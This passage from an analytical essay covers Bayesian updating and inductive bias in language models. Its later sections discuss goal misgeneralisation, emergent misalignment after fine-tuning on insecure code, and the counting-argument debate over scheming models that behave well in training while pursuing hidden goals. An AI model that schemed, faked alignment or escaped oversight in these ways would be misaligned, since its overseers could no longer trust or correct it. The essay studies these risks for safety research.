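This shows that a model can apply Bayes's theorem to a prior it is given, which is a different skill from updating its own opinions consistently. Filbry and colleagues tested for consistent updating by looking for Dutch books, sets of bets at a model's own stated probabilities that lose money whatever happens. Across separate conversations, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule of probability. Within one conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 failed in only one of 30 scenarios.

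*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. It measures consistency as the correlation between actual and ideal updates, so a model that always updated by half the ideal amount would get a perfect score. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same kind of measure in games and found that consistency declined as play went on.

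### From failed tests to "not Bayesian"

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. An agent that conditionalises from an exchangeable prior has the martingale property.
2. The order of the examples carries no information, so a Bayesian model of them should be exchangeable.
3. The language models violate the martingale property by more than a good approximation would.
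4. So they do not conditionalise, even approximately, from an exchangeable prior.
5. So they are not Bayesian.

The first premise is a theorem, and the experiments support the third, at least for the bell-curve data. One could object to the last step that a model may be coherent about a process in which order matters. For example, consider an agent that counts transitions, as in the emerald examples. After HT, it has never seen what follows a tail, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2. Whichever result it generates next, it then gives heads a probability of 1/3, so it fails the martingale test even though it conditionalises perfectly.

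Language models learn from text, where order usually matters, so the reply is plausible. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer trained specifically for statistical prediction. Shuffling its 20 examples hardly changed its predictions, although its design did not require this. Chlon and colleagues also altered Qwen's information about each example's position in the prompt, which made its predictions for exchangeable data about 21 times less variable across orders. But the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats in a task where the first example mattered and the model needed to be sensitive to order.

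But this reply explains nothing by itself, because every pattern of failure fits some prior. Its defenders also have to say what process the model expects and what follows from that. For instance, an agent that is unsure whether order matters should become more confident that it doesn't as it sees more exchangeable data, so the violations should fade. The evidence on this is mixed. When Qwen had to learn a linear relationship, its excess loss fell from 0.39 bits after 25 examples to 0.13 after 100, but Falck and colleagues saw broadly similar violations however many tosses they supplied.

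The reply also concerns only a model's probabilities for text. Two wordings of a question are different texts, so a coherent prior over texts can give "yes" a probability of 60% after one and 40% after the other. But if both wordings mean "Will Brazil win the World Cup?", those probabilities are incoherent as opinions about football. The Dutch books across conversations therefore still show that the model's opinions about the world are incoherent. Falck and colleagues limit the claim they draw from the martingale tests to exchangeable data, so the reply mostly corrects the slogan rather than their claim.

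### Guarantees for approximate updating

De Finetti's theorem assumes exchangeability. If that assumption fails, we can't represent the model's opinions as uncertainty about a fixed bias, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the model's predictions to approach the observed frequency.

Berti and colleagues prove that predictions with the martingale property converge even without exchangeability. *Weak convergence of predictive distributions* (2025) and *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) extend such results to predictions that are only approximately martingales. One sufficient condition is that the expected drifts at successive steps have a finite sum. Drifts of 1/n² meet this condition, since they add up to less than 1.65, but drifts of 1/n do not. These theorems guarantee convergence with probability 1 for sequences that the model generates itself. They do not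 show that its predictions will converge to the real coin's bias.

Kim and colleagues prove that if their training succeeds to within ε, the expected drift over any number of answers is at most a constant times √ε. This keeps the drift small but doesn't guarantee that the predictions settle. In practice, they trained the model to look no more than six answers ahead.

The excess loss that Chlon and colleagues measure also bears on whether Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. If a model's total expected excess loss over a Bayesian reference is finite on an endless sequence, the reference is absolutely continuous with respect to the model. By the theorem, the predictions of the two then converge with probability 1 under the reference. An excess that stayed at 0.02 bits per toss would add up to infinity, so this argument would no longer guarantee convergence.

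The regret bound for mixtures weakens gradually as a model departs from exact conditionalisation. With a million equally weighted rivals, exact conditionalisation limits total regret to about 20 bits. A model whose expected loss exceeds the mixture's by 0.02 bits per toss would add an expected 20 bits over 1,000 tosses and 200 over 10,000, so its average regret per toss would level off near 0.02 bits instead of shrinking to zero. The 20-bit limit holds on every sequence, but the added term is an average over sequences that the mixture generates. On a particular sequence, a model that gives the actual result a tiny probability can lose far more. Giving even odds a 1% weight in the model's predictions limits the loss on any one toss to 7.6 bits and never adds more than 0.015 bits to it.

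Bounds for data from one fixed source, such as Hoeffding's inequality, need no repair, because they never assumed conditionalisation.

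## Measuring a model's inductive bias

Whether or not a model conditionalises exactly, it favours some ways of generalising from its data over others. For a tiny network, we can find out which ones by sampling random weights, as in the experiments with Boolean functions. This method is infeasible for a large network, and it doesn't measure any bias that training adds.

Measuring complexity directly is also difficult. A common proxy is sensitivity, or how much a model's outputs change as its inputs change. Chang and colleagues point out that a simple function with large outputs can look complex by this measure. For example, doubling every output of a straight line doubles its sensitivity, but the line is still straight. Many experimenters therefore test a model in situations where the data fit several continuations, and infer its bias from which one it produces.

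### Training on ambiguous data

Data that fit two rules equally well cannot change a Bayesian learner's preference between them. An experimenter can therefore train a learner on such data and test it on cases where the rules make different predictions. The learner's answers are evidence of which rule it favoured before training.

An ordinary photograph of an elephant doesn't show whether a network relies on shape or texture, because both suggest the same label. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues by giving a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. It assigned almost all the rest to a kind of lemur and a black swan, leaving practically none for any kind of cat. People tend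 to classify such images by shape. The same architecture learned to use shape when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on a stylised version of the photographs, so its preference for texture came at least partly from the data.

In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues tried the same approach with sentences. In one task, the training sentences with one label all contained the word "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing", while the others had neither feature. A model could therefore learn to label sentences by a surface cue, the word "the", or by a grammatical one, the form of the main verb. Versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on up to a billion words tended to rely on surface cues, even when they were able to learn the grammatical ones. The standard version, trained on about 30 billion words, relied on grammatical cues much more often.

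The main weakness of these tests is that the experimenter chooses the candidate rules and decides how clearly each cue appears. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues gave a misleading result. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much each model relied on each one. In this test, the kind of networks Geirhos and colleagues studied relied mainly on local shape, which a choice between texture and overall shape would miss. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

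### When a network changes cues

The preferred rule can also depend on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will move from a simple cue to a complex one. They treat the network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has to specify a rule, and then correct the rule's predictions wherever they are uncertain or wrong:

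total bits = length of the rule + N × average loss per label

where N is the number of training examples. The length of the rule is a fixed cost, so it matters most when N is small. Accuracy matters more as N grows. If a complex rule is longer than a simple one but has a lower loss per label, the complex rule becomes the better choice at

N = (difference in length) / (difference in loss per label)

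Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and leaves a loss of 0.6 bits per label. A rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves a loss of 0.2. A third rule, which requires memorising many small watermarks, takes 20,000 bits and leaves a loss of 0.1. The table gives the total number of bits for each rule.

| Training examples | Colour | Shape | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,200 | 20,100 |
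| 10,000 | 6,100 | 4,000 | 21,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,100 | 202,000 | 120,000 |

The learner first switches at 1,900/0.4 = 4,750 examples and again at 18,000/0.1 = 180,000. If colours and watermarks are reliable only in the training data, the learner does best on new kinds of data when the number of training examples is between these two values, so more training data helps it at first and later harms it.

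Marty and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. They ran separate experiments on the switch from colour to shape and the switch from shape to watermarks. To see which cue a network was using, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured the loss of accuracy. Making the colours less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the second, as the theory predicts. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

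That is a strong result for such a simple theory, but a "short" rule here means one that this kind of network learns from few examples. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from the extra loss a network accumulates while learning it from data in which only one cue is informative. The theory predicts how a network will choose between cues from how quickly it learns each of them alone, but it does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It also covers only rules that use separate cues, whereas the real networks mixed cues near the switching points and changed over gradually.

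### Iterated in-context learning

An ambiguous dataset compares a few rules that the experimenter has thought of. Iterated in-context learning is meant to recover a model's whole prior over some quantity, such as how long men live, without changing its weights. Psychologists first used the method on people. For lifespans, it works as follows:

1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask how long he will live.
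2. If it answers 80, pick a random age between 1 and 80.
3. Present this as the age of a new man, and ask again.

The answers eventually settle into a distribution. If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, that distribution is its prior. To see why, let h be the model's answer and d the data it sees next, which the experimenter draws from P(d | h). Suppose that at some stage h has the prior distribution P(h). The probability of h and d together is then

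P(h) × P(d | h) = P(d) × P(h | d)

We could also produce such a pair as on the right-hand side, by drawing d first and then drawing h from the posterior given d. The model draws its next answer from this same posterior, so that answer has the same distribution as h, which is the prior. If the chain reaches the prior, it therefore stays there, and it gets there from any starting point as long as every answer can eventually lead to every other. Statisticians call this procedure a Gibbs sampler.

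Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the model's prior gives 0.8 a probability of 90%. We start the chain at 0.2 and show the model one toss per round. The probability that it answers 0.8 is about 75% after one round, 87% after two and 90% after three, so the starting value soon has little effect.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each with GPT-4. The most common answers for lifespans, cake baking times and other everyday quantities matched those from earlier experiments on people. The chains also produced dates for events that models tend to avoid predicting, with a median of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

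Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a prior recovered in this way could predict GPT-4's other answers. In one task, GPT-4 saw how often a gene was active with and without a certain protein, and estimated the protein's effect. They recovered a prior over the strength of such effects, then asked for new estimates from samples of different sizes. A Bayesian calculation with this prior predicted the new estimates only a little better than one with a uniform prior. Its correlation with GPT-4's estimates was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior, when the protein activated the gene, and 0.79 compared with 0.72 when the protein suppressed it, although in the second case the uniform prior gave a slightly smaller typical error.

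GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin tosses and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Its answers clustered near 0 and 100, consistent with a prior that most coins are almost completely biased. People's answers show a similar pattern.

### Models that do not sample

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found another way to produce this pattern. Suppose a model reports the observed frequency, so that after seven heads in ten tosses it always predicts 70 in the next hundred. The experimenter then simulates ten tosses with a 0.7 chance of heads, shows the model the result, and repeats the process. The number of heads changes from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The expected number of heads never changes, so 70% of chains that start with seven heads end at 10 and 30% at 0. The answers pile up at the extremes even though the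 model never sampled from a posterior.

The final distribution in this case depends on where the chain starts, unlike a Gibbs sampler's. Cui and Yu therefore suggest starting chains at different values and comparing the results. They tried this with six models.

| Model | Final estimates of the chance of heads |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Near 0 or 1, in proportions that depend on the start |
| GPT-4o | Near 1 from every start |
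| Gemma 2 2B | Near 0 from every start |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around 0.5 from every start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low from every start |

GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as if it were reporting the observed frequency. GPT-4o may have done nearly the same, but it avoided predicting zero heads, so the chain could get stuck only at all heads. When Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy, however, all six models gave much the same distribution from every starting value. They did not repeat the coin test on the GPT-4 model that Zhu and Griffiths had used, so it is unclear whether that model's two-peaked distribution is a real prior.

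A Gibbs sampler eventually stops depending on its starting point, but so can the chain of an agent that isn't sampling. Suppose an agent has Laplace's uniform prior over the chance of heads and always reports its best estimate, which is (k + 1)/12 after k heads in ten tosses. Its chain stops depending on the starting point, but the standard deviation of its answers settles at about 0.22, while that of its prior is 0.29. An experimenter who treated the answers as samples from the prior would overestimate the agent's confidence that coins are roughly fair.

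The method's main weakness is its assumption about how the model answers. The experimenter also has to generate data from the same P(d | h) that the model uses to infer h, because the proof assumes the two match. Falck and colleagues' finding of inconsistent updating is another reason for caution. Researchers are still developing such chains. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) uses them to make a model's answers more consistent with each other, and warns that they may take many rounds to converge.

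### Inferring a prior from a model's probabilities

With an open model, an experimenter can read the exact probability of each answer without waiting for a chain to settle. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, try to infer a prior from these probabilities. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because it infers a cause from its effects.

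The method relies on the fact that Bayes's theorem is a simple sum when we write it with the logarithms of odds:

log odds of the answers = log prior odds + log odds from the evidence

If a prompt favours one answer over another by 2 to 1, and the model gives odds of 6 to 1, the prior odds must have been 3 to 1. Real answers are noisy, so Cheng and colleagues combine many prompts. Let y_i be the model's log odds on prompt i, and δ_i the contribution of the evidence in that prompt. If the noise follows a bell curve, the most probable value of the log prior odds is

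u = Σ (y_i − δ_i) / (m + τσ²)

where m is the number of prompts and σ² is the variance of the noise. The constant τ reflects an initial assumption that the possible answers are about equally likely, and it matters less as m grows. Cheng and colleagues are careful to say that they do not assume the model really works like this. They treat the inferred prior as a summary of its behaviour.

The first test of the method used no language model. It started with a chosen prior over 26 possible answers, added known evidence that favoured two of them, and generated noisy outputs. The method recovered a close match to the original prior, and its 95% intervals contained the true values. Averaging the outputs gave a worse match because the average mixed the prior with the evidence. This is a fair check of the calculation, but the artificial data satisfied the method's assumptions, and the method was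 given the correct values of δ_i.

In the experiments with real models, Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that they thought contained no relevant evidence, and set every δ_i to the same value. They gave two Gemma models and one Llama model 200 random strings of letters, and asked how far someone had shifted the alphabet to encrypt each one. The models strongly preferred some shifts to others. One Gemma model concentrated on a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of three. But the prompt called the code a Caesar cipher, which may have been evidence for that answer.

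They then used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. They selected questions whose text does not contain enough information to answer. A typical example might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. One answer fits the stereotype, one goes against it, and the correct one is that we can't tell. They inferred a separate prior for each of six subjects, including age, disability and religion.

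The usual BBQ score for such questions is, in effect, the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it. Suppose one model gives the stereotyped answer 55% of the time, the opposite answer 35% and "can't tell" 10%. Another gives the stereotyped answer 20% of the time and "can't tell" the other 80%. Both models score 0.2, although the first guesses 90% of the time and the second only 20%.

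Cheng and colleagues found that the larger Gemma model had similar scores for disability and religion but different inferred priors. For disability, the prior put little weight on "can't tell" and a lot on both other answers. For religion, it put most of the weight on "can't tell" and most of the rest on the stereotype. The smaller Gemma model often split its weight fairly evenly between the stereotype and its opposite, which gives a score near zero even though the model is still guessing without grounds.

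These distinctions are useful, but it is less clear how much the inverse problem contributes to them. If every δ_i is zero, the formula for u is nearly a plain average of the model's log odds. The method's main weakness is that it cannot separate a prior from evidence common to all the prompts. If some feature of the wording favours one answer by 2 to 1 every time, the method counts this as part of the prior. Testing more prompts with the same wording would narrow the intervals without correcting this error.

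### The inductive bias probe

A model may also have a bias that shows up only when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) introduced a test for this, called an inductive bias probe. The test starts from an assumed rule about which features of an input matter, and these features are called the input's state. In the board game Othello, for instance, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting position on the board. Different lists can lead to the same position.

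The experimenter invents many small tasks in which the correct output depends only on the state, for example by randomly labelling each board position 0 or 1. For each task, the experimenter then trains a separate copy of the model on a few examples and has it predict the labels of other inputs. The examples usually don't determine the label of a position the copy has not seen. But if the model generalises by position, each copy should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and lists that lead to different positions should often get different labels.

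In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. In Newton's physics, the state of a solar system consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 tasks that depended on these quantities in a simple way and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on 100 examples of each task. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

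Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program to search for a formula that matched the transformer's predictions. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simpler learner the true state and repeated the experiment, the program found Newton's law every time.

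The Othello results suggest that a model may learn which next moves are legal instead of the full position. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer generalise more by position, although about 90% of its top predictions were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to group together positions with the same legal next moves. Knowing those moves is enough to predict a legal move but not to tell who is winning.

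Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on planets partly to how Vafa's group set up the transformer. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training inputs. They then looked for linear combinations of the network's internal values that matched physical quantities. The table gives the share of variation these combinations explained.

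| Earlier positions the network could use | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network that could look back 100 steps represented the ellipse that the planet was following, as Kepler did, while one that saw only two positions represented the force, as Newton did. The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network more or less has to work out the acceleration to predict a third position from two. The networks that looked back further also made more accurate predictions, so anyone who chose a design for its accuracy would have ended up with one that represented the ellipse rather than the force.

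This is good evidence that small design choices change what a network learns, but Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks. A network can represent a quantity without using it when learning a new task, so we do not yet know whether the network that represented the force would also extrapolate by Newton's law.

The probe's main weakness, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenter must specify the state in advance. A poor result shows that the model does not generalise by that state, but the experimenter has to guess what it does use. The result also depends on how the copies are fine-tuned, because fine-tuning has its own inductive bias.

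### A measured bias is an inductive conclusion

Each of these methods uses a finite number of tests. Suppose a model follows shape rather than texture on all 300 test images in which the two conflict. If the images are independent draws from one source, we can be 95% confident that the model would follow texture on at most about 1% of further images from that source. Like the bounds for a spam filter, this bound does not cover other sources. A model that followed shape on every kind of image in the test and texture on every other kind would have produced the same results.

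The coloured digits provide a realistic example of this possibility, which may sound as artificial as grue. An experimenter who tested networks only at moderate training set sizes would have concluded that they rely more on shape than on watermarks, but with enough additional data, the same kind of network relied more on watermarks. Similarly, tests cannot reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation) if the right goal would lead to the same behaviour in every test.

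Adding tests rules out particular alternatives, but after any finite number of tests, many possible biases still fit the results and differ on untested cases. To choose between them, the experimenter needs a prior about models. Cheng and colleagues state part of theirs explicitly, using τ and a bell curve. Others rely on a tacit prior when they assume that a model's behaviour will not change just outside the range they tested. This assumption is often reasonable, especially if they know something about the model's design and training data. But any guarantee of generalisation we get from measuring a model's prior still depends on our own prior about models.

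## What training selects when the data fit several rules

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play the game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so the agent could earn the same reward by following either "get the coin" or "go right". When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

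In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. It can do more harm than an agent that has lost its skills and just bumps into things, because it is still good at reaching outcomes, but they are the wrong ones.

### Which rule the CoinRun agent learned

The success rate alone can hide that an agent has learned the wrong rule. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. But a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way.

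Instead of "go right", the agent might have learned another wrong rule that fitted the training levels, such as "run to the wall at the end". Langosco's group tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. So two parts of the network, trained on the same levels, extrapolated in different ways, and neither learned to value the coin.

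In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so this preference came from the training procedure's prior.

A little variety in the training levels largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. When 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A Bayesian learner would behave similarly, because "go right" no longer fits the data. But an agent can keep following a wrong rule despite some contrary evidence. In a maze where the target was always near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept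 heading for the corner unless the region containing the target was quite large.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Language models can also generalise further than their training data require. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

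The training examples were all about code, so they fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user". In a control experiment with the same code, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad effect disappeared. That makes sense if the effect depends on what the examples suggest about the assistant, since a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who needed it.

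A toy calculation shows how a prior could produce this result. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to "this assistant harms users in everything it does" and 1/10,000 to "this assistant harms users only when it writes code". Both hypotheses predict the insecure examples equally well, so the broad one stays ten times as probable as the narrow one, however many examples the model sees. This is at best a rough picture, because fine-tuning is not conditionalisation and the real model misbehaved in only some of its answers.

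There is some direct evidence that a model's state before fine-tuning affects how it generalises. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task, looking for a solution that fitted the training data equally well without causing broad misalignment, but found no strong example. This suggests that training reaches the broad solution easily, though a different method might still find a narrow one.

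The broad effect can vary in kind as well as in strength. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two fine-tuned models can give misaligned answers equally often but misbehave in entirely different ways. It introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each model with one fine-tuned on harmless data. Without this comparison, an experimenter could mistake a side effect of fine-tuning in general for an effect of the harmful examples.

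### Pretraining text about AI

If a model's expectations about assistants influence how it generalises, the text that formed those expectations should matter too. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

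We would expect this result if a model's prior reflects its training data. A prompt that begins "you are an AI assistant" doesn't specify what kind of assistant, so the model has to fill the gap from its training data. Because the researchers controlled the text, the experiment gives better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing models would. But it measured answers to questions about hypothetical situations. A model that picks the right action in a short scenario may act differently in a long task, where other parts of its training matter more.

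### The counting argument

These experiments show that training can select an unintended rule, but not how often we should expect it to. Some researchers have tried to answer that question by counting. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it to pursue some other goal later. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable model that understood its situation could behave well in training for the sake of almost any long-term goal.
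2. Very few of these goals are the one its developers intended.
3. We have no reason to think that training favours the intended goal, so each goal is about equally likely.
4. Therefore, training will probably produce a model with an unintended goal.

The first premise makes this case different from CoinRun, where the wrong rule earned full reward only because of where the coins were. A schemer's goal can be unrelated to its training tasks. A model that cared only about making paperclips would still have a reason to give helpful answers if unhelpful ones would lead its developers to change it.

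Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a version of the argument in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He compares three kinds of model to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. The Christ-like model has exactly the intended values, and there is essentially only one way to have them. The Luther-like model uses an outside source to determine what its developers want, as Luther used the Bible, and there are several ways to do that. The Pascal-like model obeys because obeying serves its own goals, and a great many goals would give it a reason to obey.

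Joe Carlsmith sets out a similar argument in his report *Scheming AIs*, but he prefers a weaker, "hazy" version. He argues only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further reason to dismiss it. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

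19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to almost all the other problems. If each function had been equally likely, the network would have had practically no chance of learning to add. But it generalised to new problems.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained a network to do this. It classified the training data almost perfectly but was right on less than 53% of new cases, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new cases. The bad solutions were often close to the good ones, but ordinary training did not select them.

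This refutes the third premise if "equally likely" means equally likely for every function. Belrose and Pope trace the failure to the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how we describe the possibilities. Huemer's version of the principle could make the argument work if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour. They think this is unlikely, because a general-purpose planner that could serve any goal would be hard to learn. In their view, a goal is usually just a convenient description of a system's habits.

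They conclude that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of arising on its own. Their objection removes a reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect something else, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Their positive reasons are brief. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. This could be right, but the CoinRun agent was also biased towards easy rules, and that bias was part of the problem.

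### Counting programs or weights

Defenders of the counting argument reply that it was always meant to count the programs or weight settings that produce each function, rather than the functions themselves, and that simple functions have more of them. Suppose every program is 20,000 bits long and a rule for addition takes 1,000 bits. The other 19,000 bits can be anything, so 2^19,000 programs can add. A program that memorises the 992 answers needs at least 14,200 bits to store them, which leaves at most 5,800. Even if those bits determine its answers to other problems, there are only about 2^5,800 such programs. Programs that add outnumber programs that memorise by more than 2^13,000 to one, so this way of counting correctly predicts generalisation.

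It may still predict unintended goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observes that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A program whose goal is set by whatever is in the unused bits therefore has more versions than one that specifies the intended goal. Unlike the program that memorises sums, it doesn't need to store the right answers. It can work them out, as an honest program would, and give them because doing so serves its goal.

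However, a schemer needs some extra machinery to work out that good behaviour will pay. Suppose this takes s bits, that specifying the intended goal takes g bits, and that half of all goals would make scheming worthwhile. If the two kinds of program are otherwise the same, then

schemers / intended = ½ × 2^(g − s)

If g is 50 and s is 30, schemers outnumber programs with the intended goal by about 500,000 to one. If s is 70, programs with the intended goal outnumber schemers by about two million to one. A small error in either estimate can therefore reverse the conclusion, and nobody has good estimates of either. A network trained on human text might already represent "helpfulness" so well that specifying it as the goal takes very few bits, which would make g small. The network might also have learned to reason about its own training for other purposes, which would make s small too.

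Factors other than program length also matter. A schemer has to keep track of both what is true and what it should appear to believe, so it does more computation for each answer. If networks are more likely to learn functions that they can compute quickly, this would make scheming less likely. Hubinger accepts that the right count would be over the weights of real networks, and that nobody understands these networks well enough to do it.

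### Evidence that would decide

The CoinRun experiments are evidence against indifference over functions. When 2% of the coins were in random places, the agent could have learned any of a huge number of strange rules that matched those particular levels, but it mostly learned to get the coin. Counting programs instead of functions would predict this, since "get the coin" is a much shorter rule. But the CoinRun agent could not have schemed, because it did not know it was in training, so its success is little evidence about models that could.

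Researchers would learn more by training many capable models from different random starting weights, on data that fit both the intended goal and scheming. If the argument about programs is right, unintended goals should become more common as the intended goal becomes harder to specify, and less common as scheming requires more computation. Researchers would also need a way to distinguish schemers from models with the intended goal, since a good schemer would pass ordinary tests. They might look for differences inside the models, or create situations in which a schemer would believe nobody was watching.

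Researchers could also study how selection works instead of what it selects from. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives an example from biology. Presumably very few of the DNA strings that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution has produced many such animals with legs because legs are useful on land. One reader replied that friendly goals are still rare under almost any reasonable way of describing the possibilities. This is a good reason to ask for a specific account of why training would favour them, but counting the possibilities cannot rule out such an account. Engineers also select models by choosing the training data and discarding models that behave badly, though they can select only on behaviour they can observe.

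### Equal scores and different rules

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that training may select the wrong rule even if the intended one fits the data best. They rely on a result from singular learning theory that a Bayesian learner may prefer a simple solution until it has enough data to favour a more accurate one. If a shortcut has a loss 0.001 nats higher than the intended solution but a learning coefficient lower by 10, the learner switches to the intended solution at about 117,000 examples. With less data, it settles on the shortcut, even though the data as a whole specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

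Human values could be a case of this kind, since they involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A simple rule such as "say what the rater would like to hear" might agree with them on nearly every training example. Pepin Lehalleur's group can point to transformers that generalise first and memorise later as evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly, but those were small models on a regression task.

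The group claims more broadly that two networks with the same loss can do the same task by different internal methods, and so may generalise differently. The difference may appear only in new situations, so equal test scores do not show that both networks are safe to deploy.

The group concludes that we need to understand how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour. It uses the history of steam engines to answer the objection that engineers have made great progress without such a theory. People built steam engines by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such a theory is possible for neural networks, and the group admits that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

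### Learning a prior that people endorse

If training data leave the choice of rule to the network's prior, we could try to replace that prior with a better one, and Christiano has proposed a way to do this. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that he had two worries about a neural network's ordinary prior. One is that "give the answer that will look best to people" may be a simpler rule than "give the true answer", and the two rules give the same answers whenever people can check. The other is that a network may learn to pursue some goal of its own and predict well only as a means to it.

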